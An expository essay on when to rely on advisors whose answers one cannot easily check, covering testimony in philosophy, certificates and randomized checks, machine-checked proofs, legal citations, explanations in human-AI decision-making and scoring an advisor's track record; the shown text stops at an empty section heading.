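# When to rely on an advisor you cannot easily check: reliability, verifiability and the cost of checking

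## What it means to rely on an advisor

People get most of the information they act on from someone or something else. Doctors, lawyers, thermometers and AI systems give answers that their users could not have worked out themselves and often have no practical way to test. Philosophers study this dependence in social epistemology, the branch of the theory of knowledge that deals with what people learn from one another. Statisticians, psychologists and engineers also study it, mostly in terms of error rates and inspection. Users have to decide when to act on such an answer, when to check it first and when to disregard it.

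A 68-year-old woman who feels well goes in for a routine check-up. Her doctor finds atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots, and recommends a blood thinner for the rest of her life. The drug lowers the risk of a stroke but raises the risk of serious bleeding. She has to decide whether to take it, though she cannot read the heart trace and has not seen the clinical trials. Even if she takes the pills and never has a stroke, she will not learn whether she would have had one without them.

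The doctor is the patient's *advisor*. An advisor is any source of answers a person may act on, whether a human expert, an instrument or an AI system. The patient is a *layperson*, someone who cannot settle the question from her own knowledge, even if she is an expert in another field. If she takes the pills because the doctor recommended them, that is *reliance*. If she also lets the clinic adjust her dose every month without looking at each change herself, that is *delegation*.

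The doctor's *reliability* is the share of the doctor's answers to a given kind of question that are right; the same doctor may be very good on heart rhythms and poor on back pain. *Calibration* is how well the doctor's stated confidence matches how often the doctor is right. If a well-calibrated doctor calls a set of diagnoses 80 per cent certain, about 80 per cent of them should prove right. A *track record*, the doctor's past answers scored against what turned out to be true, would let the patient judge both, but she is unlikely to have one. *Verifiability* is how easily and surely this particular patient can find out whether the answer is right. The *cost of checking* includes time, money and skill, and also false alarms, such as a second doctor wrongly talking her out of a drug she needs. An *escaped error* is a wrong recommendation that she acts on because no check caught it.

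### Believing on evidence one has not seen

Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* points out that a patient who believes her doctor learns something she would not otherwise have known. With so much at stake, she may also want to understand why it is true. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that knowing without understanding is the normal condition of anyone who lives in a complex society.

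Hardwig begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his own irregular heartbeat is of a particular kind. He could track down the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. So he proposes a formula in which person A has evidence for a claim, p, and person B has none but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, for instance because A has carried out the necessary inquiry. B may lack the talent ever to repeat that inquiry, and may be unable to judge or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig holds that B's belief is still rational, because otherwise a society's members would become less rational the more the society knew.

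Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics experiment reported by 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places analysed the data to isolate 47 events of the kind they wanted. One group analysed about a third of the data, which took 40 people about 60 person-years. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article came about. Hardwig leaves the reader to choose between two conclusions. If anyone knows the result, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community as a whole knows it.

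In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called such reliance blind. Alvin Goldman notes in *Experts* (2001) that the paper first describes trust as "at least partially blind" and later drops the qualifier. Laypeople cannot see the advisor's evidence, so they also have trouble judging whether the advisor is any good. The right questions will expose only a few obvious quacks. Goldman dislikes the word "blind" because it seems to imply that nobody could be justified in trusting an expert, though Hardwig had set out to defend such trust.

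Part of the difficulty comes from an odd claim in the 1985 paper, that B's reasons are no evidence for p at all. The case for p, on this view, is just as strong after B hears about A's evidence as it was before. In the ordinary language of probability this looks wrong. Suppose the patient starts out thinking it 30 per cent likely that the drug is right for her, and suppose such doctors recommend it to 90 in 100 of the patients who should have it and to 10 in 100 of those who should not. After the recommendation, the probability is

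(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

She has gone from 30 to 79 per cent on the doctor's word, without seeing a single trial. Hardwig accepts that the dispute depends on what one means by "evidence", and most of his argument needs only the weaker point that B's reasons depend on A's. The calculation does show that she cannot see why the drug is right for her, but that someone could in principle find out the figures of 90 and 10.

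### Two theories of testimony

Philosophers call anything one person tells another *testimony*, and they disagree about what entitles the hearer to believe it. Some think the hearer has a default right to believe it. Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, which Goldman discusses, entitles people to accept whatever someone presents to them as true, provided they understand it and have no stronger reason against it. Burge does not think this entitlement comes from experience. Richard Foley likewise finds it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us when we have no particular information about how reliable they are. C. A. J. Coady supports the view largely because the alternative, first establishing that people generally tell the truth, fails. If I check Alice's word against Bill's, I then need Carly to vouch for Bill, and so on without end. People also don't have time to confirm history,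 medicine and biology in person.

The other group wants evidence about the speaker. This view descends from David Hume, who had no doubt that people need testimony; Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes him as saying that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful". But on the Humean theory, the hearer has to infer that a report is probably true from experience of how reports have turned out. Elizabeth Fricker asks more narrowly for reasons to think this speaker reliable on this subject and this occasion. The demand for evidence is meant to guard against gullibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains that a default right to believe speakers would seem to cover a random blogger about whom the reader knows nothing good or bad.

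Critics of Fricker's view cite the three-year-old, who has hardly any evidence about her parents' accuracy but surely learns from them anyway, and the traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel. Fricker exempts young children from the requirement. Goldman suspects that children have more evidence than the critics suppose, because the first reports children hear are about things they can see the speaker looking at, such as a cat or a toy.

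The dispute between the two theories is unresolved, but it matters less for the patient than one might expect. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some justification for believing the descriptions, but then opens their eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Both theories imply that the driver should now stop believing the descriptions. On the default theory, the blindfold is a strong enough reason to cancel the driver's entitlement to believe them. On the evidence theory, the driver had been assuming that people who describe traffic are usually looking at it, and can no longer rely on that assumption here.

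Evidence about a speaker can also count in their favour. A sophisticated theorem deserves more belief when it comes from a mathematics professor than when it comes from a nine-year-old. And if two cardiologists contradict each other, a default right to believe each of them doesn't settle which one the patient should believe. The patient needs evidence about the cardiologists themselves, and Goldman describes five sources of such evidence that a layperson might use.

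### Trust and mere reliance

Evidence that an advisor is usually right supports reliance, but trust, as many philosophers use the word, requires more. As a first approximation, Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) defines trust as accepting that another person could harm you through ill will or indifference while not expecting them to. Reliance needs only dependable behaviour. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People can also keep relying after they stop trusting. Customers who learn that somebody has poisoned food in the local shop may still buy there, counting on the new guards to deter poisoners.

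Baier wrote that the trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* cites this sentence to correct later writers, who often took her to mean that every breach of trust is a betrayal. A doctor who prescribed the drug for a manufacturer's fee would betray the patient, and one who barely glanced at the trace would let her down. A heart monitor with a loose lead could only disappoint her, however badly its error hurt her.

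The difference affects what a person should ask about an advisor, and whom they can blame. A doctor's motives matter, and Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse an expert's view on the ground that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. A monitor has no motives to examine, so the remaining questions are how often it errs and whether people built and tested it honestly.

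Many philosophers think we can rely on AI systems, as we do on the monitor, but cannot trust them. According to *Keep Trusting*, Thomas Metzinger, who sat on a European expert group on AI, is among those who regard the phrase "trustworthy AI" as a category mistake. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) gives a more practical reason. Depending on a human expert is acceptable because somebody in the community understands the matter and has to answer questions about it. Current AI systems have no reputation to lose and no profession can discipline them, although their developers can be held accountable. Researchers also depend on colleagues whose work they cannot inspect, and the accepted view is that this takes trust between people who are accountable to one another. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that this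 view does not cover some AI systems, which are *opaque*, meaning that nobody can follow the steps by which they reach a result. Since these systems are not accountable either, scientists can only rely on them, and must do so blindly.

"Blindly" seems too strong when competent people have tested the system on cases with known answers. The patient need not trust the monitor itself if she can trust the people who compared its readings with those of a better one. She is then relying on the testers, and her trust is justified only to the extent that their tests were sound.

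### Expert or instrument?

*Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (Eloïse Boisseau, 2026) disputes the idea that AI systems deserve the same blind trust as human experts because both are opaque to laypeople. In the popular analogy behind this idea, a layperson can't follow the reasoning of a cardiologist or an AI system, so people who accept blind trust in the cardiologist should accept it in the system. In a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, Boisseau also objects to describing such systems as "making decisions" or "issuing diagnoses".

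Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of trust and *epistemic authority*, not to prove that AI is an expert. An advisor has epistemic authority when it is so much better placed on a subject than a person that the person has reason to defer to it. They reject Boisseau's objections and regard AI as a new kind of case, in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other.

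Hardwig's argument gives some support to Boisseau's doubt. He holds that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. A patient can't inspect a cardiologist's reasoning, but other cardiologists can, and they can find fault with it. Nobody can inspect the reasoning of some AI systems, so these systems differ from the cardiologist even if both seem equally opaque to the patient. On the other hand, Majszak and Sartori are right to separate authority from expertise, as others do. *Experts or Authorities* denies that AI systems can be experts, because expertise takes understanding, but allows that they may come to have a form of authority. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes AI systems as measuring instruments that learn, and argues that they make it harder to distinguish instruments from agents because they draw inferences that scientists used to draw.

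One can also set the classification aside. Testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack, so Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes modelling them *as if* they were human testifiers, carrying over only the similarities relevant to the question. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, leave open whether AI systems have beliefs and ask instead for demonstrable competence, testable claims and good epistemic conduct. This approach is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. An AI system can be tested on a thousand solved cases, like an instrument, and can answer follow-up questions, like an expert, but it has no licence or reputation of its own to back its answers.

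### Reliability and verifiability

How often any advisor is right is separate from how easily a given person can tell whether it is right. The examples in this table are for an ordinary adult without special training.

| | Easy for this person to check | Hard for this person to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Usually right** | A calculator's square root: multiply it by itself | A good cardiologist's reading of a heart trace |
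| **Often wrong** | A friend's guess at a forgotten password: type it in | A pundit's forecast of who will govern in twenty years |

The password example shows that a poor advisor can be safe to use if its answers are easy to check. Suppose an advisor is right only half the time, but a check catches 99 of every 100 mistakes. Out of 1,000 answers, 500 are wrong and the check misses 5 of them. An advisor who is right 95 per cent of the time but can't be checked leaves 50 mistakes uncaught. Verifiability also depends on who is asking. A second cardiologist could check the heart trace in minutes, so the patient can make the answer easier to check by paying for an appointment, though she then relies on the second cardiologist.

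### Four options

Anyone who receives advice can accept it, check it, work the matter out alone or withhold judgement. Hardwig thinks a rational layperson will usually accept it. A patient may object to her doctor's advice, but only people with the doctor's training can judge whether her objection is good, and she may have to give up an objection that still seems good to her. Some philosophers go further and say an authority's answer should replace one's own reasons altogether, a view called *preemption*.

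Checking usually means asking somebody else, which, as Hardwig observes, extends a person's reliance on experts rather than ending it. But the patient cares more about the stroke than about her intellectual independence, and a second doctor who does not share the first one's blind spots may still catch an error.

He insists that a patient should not make her own diagnosis, even after reading up on the problem. That seems right for the heart trace, though the reading may still help her ask her doctor better questions. The same advice would be wrong for a restaurant bill, which most people can add up for themselves.

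Hardwig recommends withholding judgement, where possible, when even the best experts disagree. This is easier with beliefs than with decisions. The patient can stay undecided for months about whether the doctor is right, but she is not taking the drug in the meantime, so her risk of a stroke is the same as if she had refused it.

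## Finding out whether an answer can be checked, and at what price

A person can check an answer only if some check exists that they have the time and money to do. The table lists the main kinds of check, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate that comes with the answer | Whether this answer meets the stated condition | Whether the condition was the right one | Typing in a suggested password |
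| A partial test | Errors of the kind the test is sensitive to | All other errors | Rounding the prices on a bill to see if the total is plausible |
| A look at the sources | Whether they exist and support the claim | What the advisor left out | Opening a court case that a lawyer cites |
| Waiting for the outcome | What happened | What would have happened otherwise | Seeing whether it rains |
| Redoing the work | Most mistakes that only one side made | Mistakes that both sides made | Measuring a room again |

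The best way to check an answer depends on the question. Waiting to see whether the answer was right is reasonable for a forecast about tomorrow, but too dangerous for a diagnosis of appendicitis.

### Answers that come with a certificate

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. They could divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and they would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. If an advisor gives them 83 and 97, they can check the answer with a single multiplication. Computer scientists use the term *certificate* for extra material that makes an answer quick to check. With a good certificate, it doesn't matter how the advisor found the answer.

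Factoring a large number takes far more computing than checking the factors. In 2020 researchers factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second. Much of the internet's encryption relies on this difference, though nobody has proved that factoring must be slow. On 27 November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Every call* about endless rumours that AI companies had broken codes in current use, but he had no specific information that this was true.

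The P versus NP problem is, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It was still open in late November 2026, when Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he was 96 per cent confident the answer is no.

Progress on finding answers can also fail to narrow the practical gap between finding and checking them. In the 3-SAT problem, one is given a list of conditions, each about three on-off switches, and must decide whether any setting of the switches meets them all. Anyone can check a proposed setting by going down the list, but trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ attempts. The exponential time hypothesis held that no method could do fundamentally better. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method still amounts to trying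 every setting on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions, which includes every problem that could fit in a computer's memory.

Certificates usually support only one kind of answer. One setting that works proves that the answer is yes, but an advisor who answers "no setting works" generally has no short proof to give, because one failed setting doesn't rule out the others. The same problem arises outside mathematics whenever an advisor claims that something does not exist, such as a cheaper flight or a court decision that goes the other way.

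### Testing part of an answer

A partial test can be much stronger than it looks. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a test for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. Suppose an advisor supplies a table C and claims that it is the product of A and B. To test the claim, the checker tosses a coin n times to make a random list r of zeros and ones, then multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times r. Each of these three products multiplies a table by a single list, which takes about n² multiplications, so one round of the test takes about 3n².

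Take these small tables, in which the advisor has written 51 where the true product has 50:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 51]

With r = (0, 1), the first calculation gives (22, 50) and the second gives (22, 51), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), both give (19, 43), so the check misses the error. Two of the four possible lists expose it.

No error does better than this, however large the tables are. If C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has some entry d that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. The comparison in row i comes out equal only if

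d × rⱼ + (a sum that depends on the other coin tosses) = 0.

Whatever the other tosses were, at most one of the two values of rⱼ can satisfy this, so a round misses the error at most half the time. After 20 rounds, each with new coin tosses, the chance of missing it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the school method.

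Faster methods of multiplying exist, but *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof, released by OpenAI on 24 November 2026, that even the best possible method takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had hoped for nearly n². If the proof is correct, Freivalds' test will always take fewer steps than redoing the product when the tables are large enough.

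An ordinary spot check is far weaker than Freivalds' test. If a table of a million entries contains one wrong number, recalculating 20 random entries has only a 20 in a million chance of finding it. Each round of Freivalds' test mixes all the entries together, so one wrong number can change the total. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that a similar method works for checking whether two long algebraic formulas are equivalent, by substituting random numbers for the variables and comparing the results. Both tests rely on the structure of arithmetic. A medical opinion has no such structure, so a patient who confirms 20 random sentences of it learns little about the sentence that matters.

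### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof is a kind of certificate, since following a proof is usually much easier than discovering it. But some proofs are too long for anyone to follow. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to roughly 1,500 configurations and checked them by computer, which took about 1,200 hours.

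The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting this result changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians had expected to be able to survey a proof from start to finish, and nobody could survey this one. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. We may have better grounds for relying on computers than the Martians have for relying on Simon, but our grounds come from experience with machines, so Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical.

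Paul Teller (1980) replied, in *Computer Proof*, that people need to survey a proof to know that they have one, but a proof that nobody can survey may still be a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on long calculations and on the empirical assumption that whoever did them made no mistakes. These are good replies to the claim that something new had happened to mathematics, but they don't settle the practical worry about whether the computer did what Appel and Haken intended.

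Proof assistants such as Lean greatly reduce that worry. The author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader doesn't have to follow the argument or trust its author. This is close to the most a certificate can do, because the check covers every step and requires no mathematical judgement.

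On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, that VP ≠ VNP. The theorem compares the determinant and the permanent, two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern with many more terms. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant of an n × n table grows no faster than a fixed power of n, but the proofs establish that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and its Lean version about 73,000 lines. Aaronson thinks the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what mathematicians would normally demand of a journal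 article.

Checking a proof this way doesn't mean understanding it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, also with a Lean certificate, and Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently nobody had yet understood it. Tymoczko's worry about surveying proofs therefore applies to more theorems than it did in 1979, though the grounds for believing those theorems are now much stronger.

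Lean can't confirm that a formal theorem is the one its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. The formal version in the post looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it. A slip that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. For example, a theorem about all numbers that are "greater than 3 and less than 2" is true whatever it claims about them, because there are no such numbers.

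A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's Lean proof against the exponential time hypothesis establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Szeider read the formal statement by hand and found that it correctly expresses this weaker result, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning about its version that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Anthropic kept the file with the statement short so that a person could make that comparison.

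How much a person still has to read depends on the definitions. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line or two to state, and in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement in the formal proof matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena, whose author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully.

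Running the check can also require a powerful machine. The same author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel itself also poses a small risk, because it has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through.

### A legal memo with ten citations

Most advice comes with sources instead of a certificate. Suppose a tenant whose heating has failed gets a memo advising that she may withhold her rent, with citations to ten court decisions. She or her lawyer can ask three questions about it. The times below are guesses at how long a competent reader would need to answer each one.

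| Question | Work for the reader | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Does each case exist? | Look up ten names in a database, at 2 minutes each | 20 minutes |
| Does each case support the claim? | Read ten decisions and see whether later courts overruled them, at 30 minutes each | 5 hours |
| Did the memo leave out contrary authority? | Search for decisions that the memo does not mention | 10 hours or more |

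Almost anyone can find invented cases by looking up the names. If one of the ten cases is fake, a reader who looks up only three has a 30 per cent chance of catching it. Reading the decisions takes more time and some legal training, but the reader may find that a real case is about shops rather than homes, or that the helpful sentence comes from a judge who was outvoted.

Searching for missing cases is a different kind of task, because the reader doesn't know what she is looking for. The ten cases might all be real and support the tenant even though a higher court ruled the other way last year, and nothing in the memo would point to that ruling. The claim that no such ruling exists is a "no" answer, like the claim that no setting of the switches works, and she can only search until continuing no longer seems worthwhile.

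An unsuccessful search is still worth something. Say the lawyer starts out thinking it 30 per cent likely that the memo omits an important contrary case, and that her search would find such a case 80 per cent of the time. If she finds nothing, the probability falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.08.

So after ten hours of work, she still has about a one in twelve chance of being caught out in court. Lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they file, but no amount of reading the cited cases would lower that chance.

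In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in food science. They studied a chatbot that answers questions from a database of facts that software had extracted from more than 155,000 papers. Its answers can go wrong because the chatbot may misreport the facts it retrieved, it may retrieve the wrong ones, or the database itself may be wrong or incomplete. In one example, a user asks why spinach is good for gout. The system recognises "gout" but overlooks "spinach", and the only sign of this is a missing row in a table.

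The researchers first watched five graduate students check answers containing planted errors, such as swapped positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. Some anchored on the answer they had read, or trusted the evidence too readily because it was neatly laid out. The researchers then built an interface that shows the evidence before the answer, and tried it with six people who had experience in food science. They sometimes noticed gaps in the database because they knew what should have been there, but they had no way to notice that a fact was missing from the retrieved evidence if they didn't already know it. Both studies were small and described behaviour without measuring error rates, though a larger sample is hardly necessary to support the last finding.

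### When an explanation works as a check

Advisors often give reasons as well as sources, but Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that reasons usually don't help people spot bad advice. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. An explanation may faithfully describe how an AI system reached its recommendation without helping the person verify it.

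In their best example, an AI system reports that there is a way through a maze. With only that report, the user can believe it, ignore it or solve the maze. But if the system also draws the path, the user can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. If 80 of 100 paths are good, only 20 mazes are left to solve, and the person and the system together may do better than either alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*. The drawn path is a certificate, and it has the usual weakness: a path that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no solution.

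A system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list the factors that counted most, such as age and prior arrests. The list may sound sensible, but it doesn't help a judge check the prediction. Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments in which a person and a system worked as a team. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and the team did not outperform both the person alone and the system alone. In five, which involved mazes and various kinds of question answering, the explanation allowed verification and the team outperformed both. In the other three, the team outperformed both although the explanation did not allow verification. But it also did so when people saw only the system's recommendation and confidence, so the gain may not have come from the explanation.

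This pattern is striking, but one should discount it somewhat because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the experiments' results were known. The doubtful cases also don't fit a stronger version of the thesis, that people can add something to an AI system's advice only by verifying it, because people in those experiments apparently contributed knowledge of their own.

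There is also direct evidence against Fok and Weld's thesis. Valerie Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, compared explanations that listed important factors with explanations that gave examples of similar past cases. The lists increased overreliance, as Fok and Weld would expect. The examples helped people achieve complementary performance, even though a similar case doesn't prove anything about the present one. They seem to have given people a hint about when the system was unreliable. "Verify" can be stretched to cover such hints, and Fok and Weld do treat verification as a matter of degree, but broadening the term makes their thesis less predictive.

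A second complication is that some people can use a given explanation to check an answer while others cannot. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration*, Julian Senoner and colleagues (2024) gave factory workers heat maps showing which part of an electronic product had led an AI system to suspect a defect. These workers scored 7.7 percentage points higher than colleagues who saw only the system's verdict, and radiologists examining chest X-rays gained 4.7 points. Fok and Weld classify similar maps in earlier image experiments as providing no verification, but a worker who knows what a bad solder joint looks like can inspect the highlighted spot and decide whether it is defective. The result fits the thesis rather well if an explanation is judged by what its user can do with it.

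Explanations can also raise accuracy because people tend to accept advice more readily when it comes with an explanation, even a poor one. If the system is right more often than they are, accepting more of its advice improves their results, and Fok and Weld suspect that this accounts for many of the reported benefits. The same people would do worse if the system were less accurate than they are.

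### Waiting for the outcome

The best way to check some answers is to wait. A person who plans a picnic around a forecast will know by evening whether it rained, which is too late for that picnic but may help with the next one. One outcome is weak evidence about the quality of advice that came with a probability, though, because a dry day is consistent with both a 30 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of rain.

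Some other advice cannot be judged even by its outcome. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described goods with *credence qualities*, which buyers cannot judge in normal use even after the purchase. Economists had already distinguished qualities a buyer can see beforehand, such as the colour of a shirt, from those discovered by use, such as the taste of tinned fish. Darby and Karni's example is the benefit of having one's appendix out. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the appendix was diseased or healthy. A pathologist could tell by examining it, but this costs extra and usually requires another expert. No examination could settle the matter for the blood thinner.

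A seller who knows that buyers can't judge what they need can sell them too much. Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel (2020) tested this in *Health Services as Credence Goods*. They sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists. In more than a quarter of the visits, the dentist recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with spare capacity did so more often, which suggests that honest differences of opinion don't fully explain the result. A real patient would have felt fine after the filling and had no reason to suspect that it was unnecessary.

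Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter (2016) found something similar in computer repair. They took computers with a known fault to repair shops, where the average bill was about €70. When the customer mentioned that an insurer would pay, the average bill rose by more than 80 per cent, mainly because shops replaced parts unnecessarily and charged for more hours.

In both experiments the researchers could judge the advice because they had established the right answer beforehand. A patient can't do that for their own tooth, but a health insurer or consumer group could test a sample of dentists this way and publish the results.

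### Redoing the work, and errors by the checker

The remaining check is to work out the answer again, or pay someone to do so. This can expose errors that no citation or partial test would reveal, but it gives up most of the benefit of having an advisor and can cost much more than the original answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One problem took a physicist about a day, even though he had co-written the paper it was based on. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, cost less than three dollars a problem on average.

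Redoing the work also produces a second answer that may be wrong. Experts had supplied a solution to each of the 50 problems, and the researchers at first marked Astra wrong on several of them. They then looked more closely, consulted the experts, and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. An automated analysis also found two problems whose wording left some conventions open, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

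This will happen more often as advisors improve. Suppose an advisor is right on 980 of 1,000 questions and an answer key is right on 950, their errors are unrelated, and they never give the same wrong answer. The key will differ from the advisor on all 20 of the advisor's wrong answers and on 5 per cent, or 49, of the 980 right ones. The advisor is therefore right in 49 of the 69 disagreements, or 71 per cent. Anyone who trusts the key will put the advisor's reliability at 93 per cent instead of 98, and will replace 49 right answers with wrong ones.

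When an advisor and an answer key disagree, it is therefore sensible to examine both answers, as Chandra and colleagues did. But examining only the disagreements has its own bias, because it misses mistakes that the advisor and the key share. Such mistakes were probably rare in the physics problems. The answers were hard to guess, so two people would seldom reach the same wrong number by accident, though they could still do so by using the same faulty formula.

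## Estimating an advisor's reliability from past results

Scoring an advisor's past answers requires knowing the right ones, which a layperson by definition lacks the expertise to work out. Goldman points out that a layperson may still be able to check them later, because the same question can be hard at one time and easy at another. His example is a predicted eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today only someone with an astronomer's knowledge can work out whether it will happen, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe can see whether it does. If an astronomer's predictions keep coming true, a layperson can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer has some way of knowing.

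Repairs work the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner can't say which part to replace, but can tell afterwards whether cold air comes out. Luck is a poor explanation for such successes when there are many possible answers. A technician who guessed among 50 equally likely faults would be right twice in a row only one time in 2,500. Ten correct yes-or-no answers in a row are weaker evidence of skill, since someone tossing a coin would get all ten right one time in 1,024.

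Goldman admits that laypeople seldom have a record of an advisor's past results to consult. A juror can't leave the courtroom to collect one for each expert witness. But hospitals, employers and consumer groups can often collect such records, and so can anyone who uses an AI system enough to keep a log.

### Scoring a record

Suppose a clinic wants to know how well a handheld heart monitor detects atrial fibrillation. It could proceed as follows.

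1. Define the kind of question. Here it is whether a trace from a patient over 65 without symptoms shows atrial fibrillation. A record from patients in intensive care would answer a different question.
2. Collect past answers that the advisor did not choose, such as every trace from March or a random sample of them. Traces that the monitor called "unclear" stay in, or it could improve its score by declining the hard ones.
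3. Score the answers blind. Cardiologists decide what each trace shows without seeing the monitor's verdict, which might sway them in doubtful cases.
4. Compare the score with a simple baseline that takes no skill.
5. Put an interval round the result to show how far chance could have moved it.

Say the clinic collects 200 traces, of which 20 show atrial fibrillation, and the monitor is right on 184, or 92 per cent. That sounds good, but calling every trace normal would have been right on 180, or 90 per cent. If p is the share of right answers and n the number of cases, a common formula for a 95 per cent interval, the Wilson interval, is

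(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) / (1 + 3.84/n).

For the monitor it runs from 87 to 95 per cent, so the lead over the baseline could easily be luck.

The monitor may still be worth having. If it found 12 of the 20 patients with atrial fibrillation and raised 8 false alarms among the 180 others, it detected 12 cases that the baseline would miss. A clinic that worries more about strokes than about false alarms should score missed cases and false alarms separately, though it will then have less data for each. With only 20 patients who have the condition, the interval for the share the monitor finds runs from 39 to 78 per cent.

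The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but ten traces from one patient are not. The same problem arises when researchers run an AI system several times on the same task. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large language models on computer tasks, deals with it by resampling. The researchers drew tasks at random from their own list, allowing repeats and keeping all attempts at a task together, and recalculated the score. They did this 1,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the scores.

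### A record without errors

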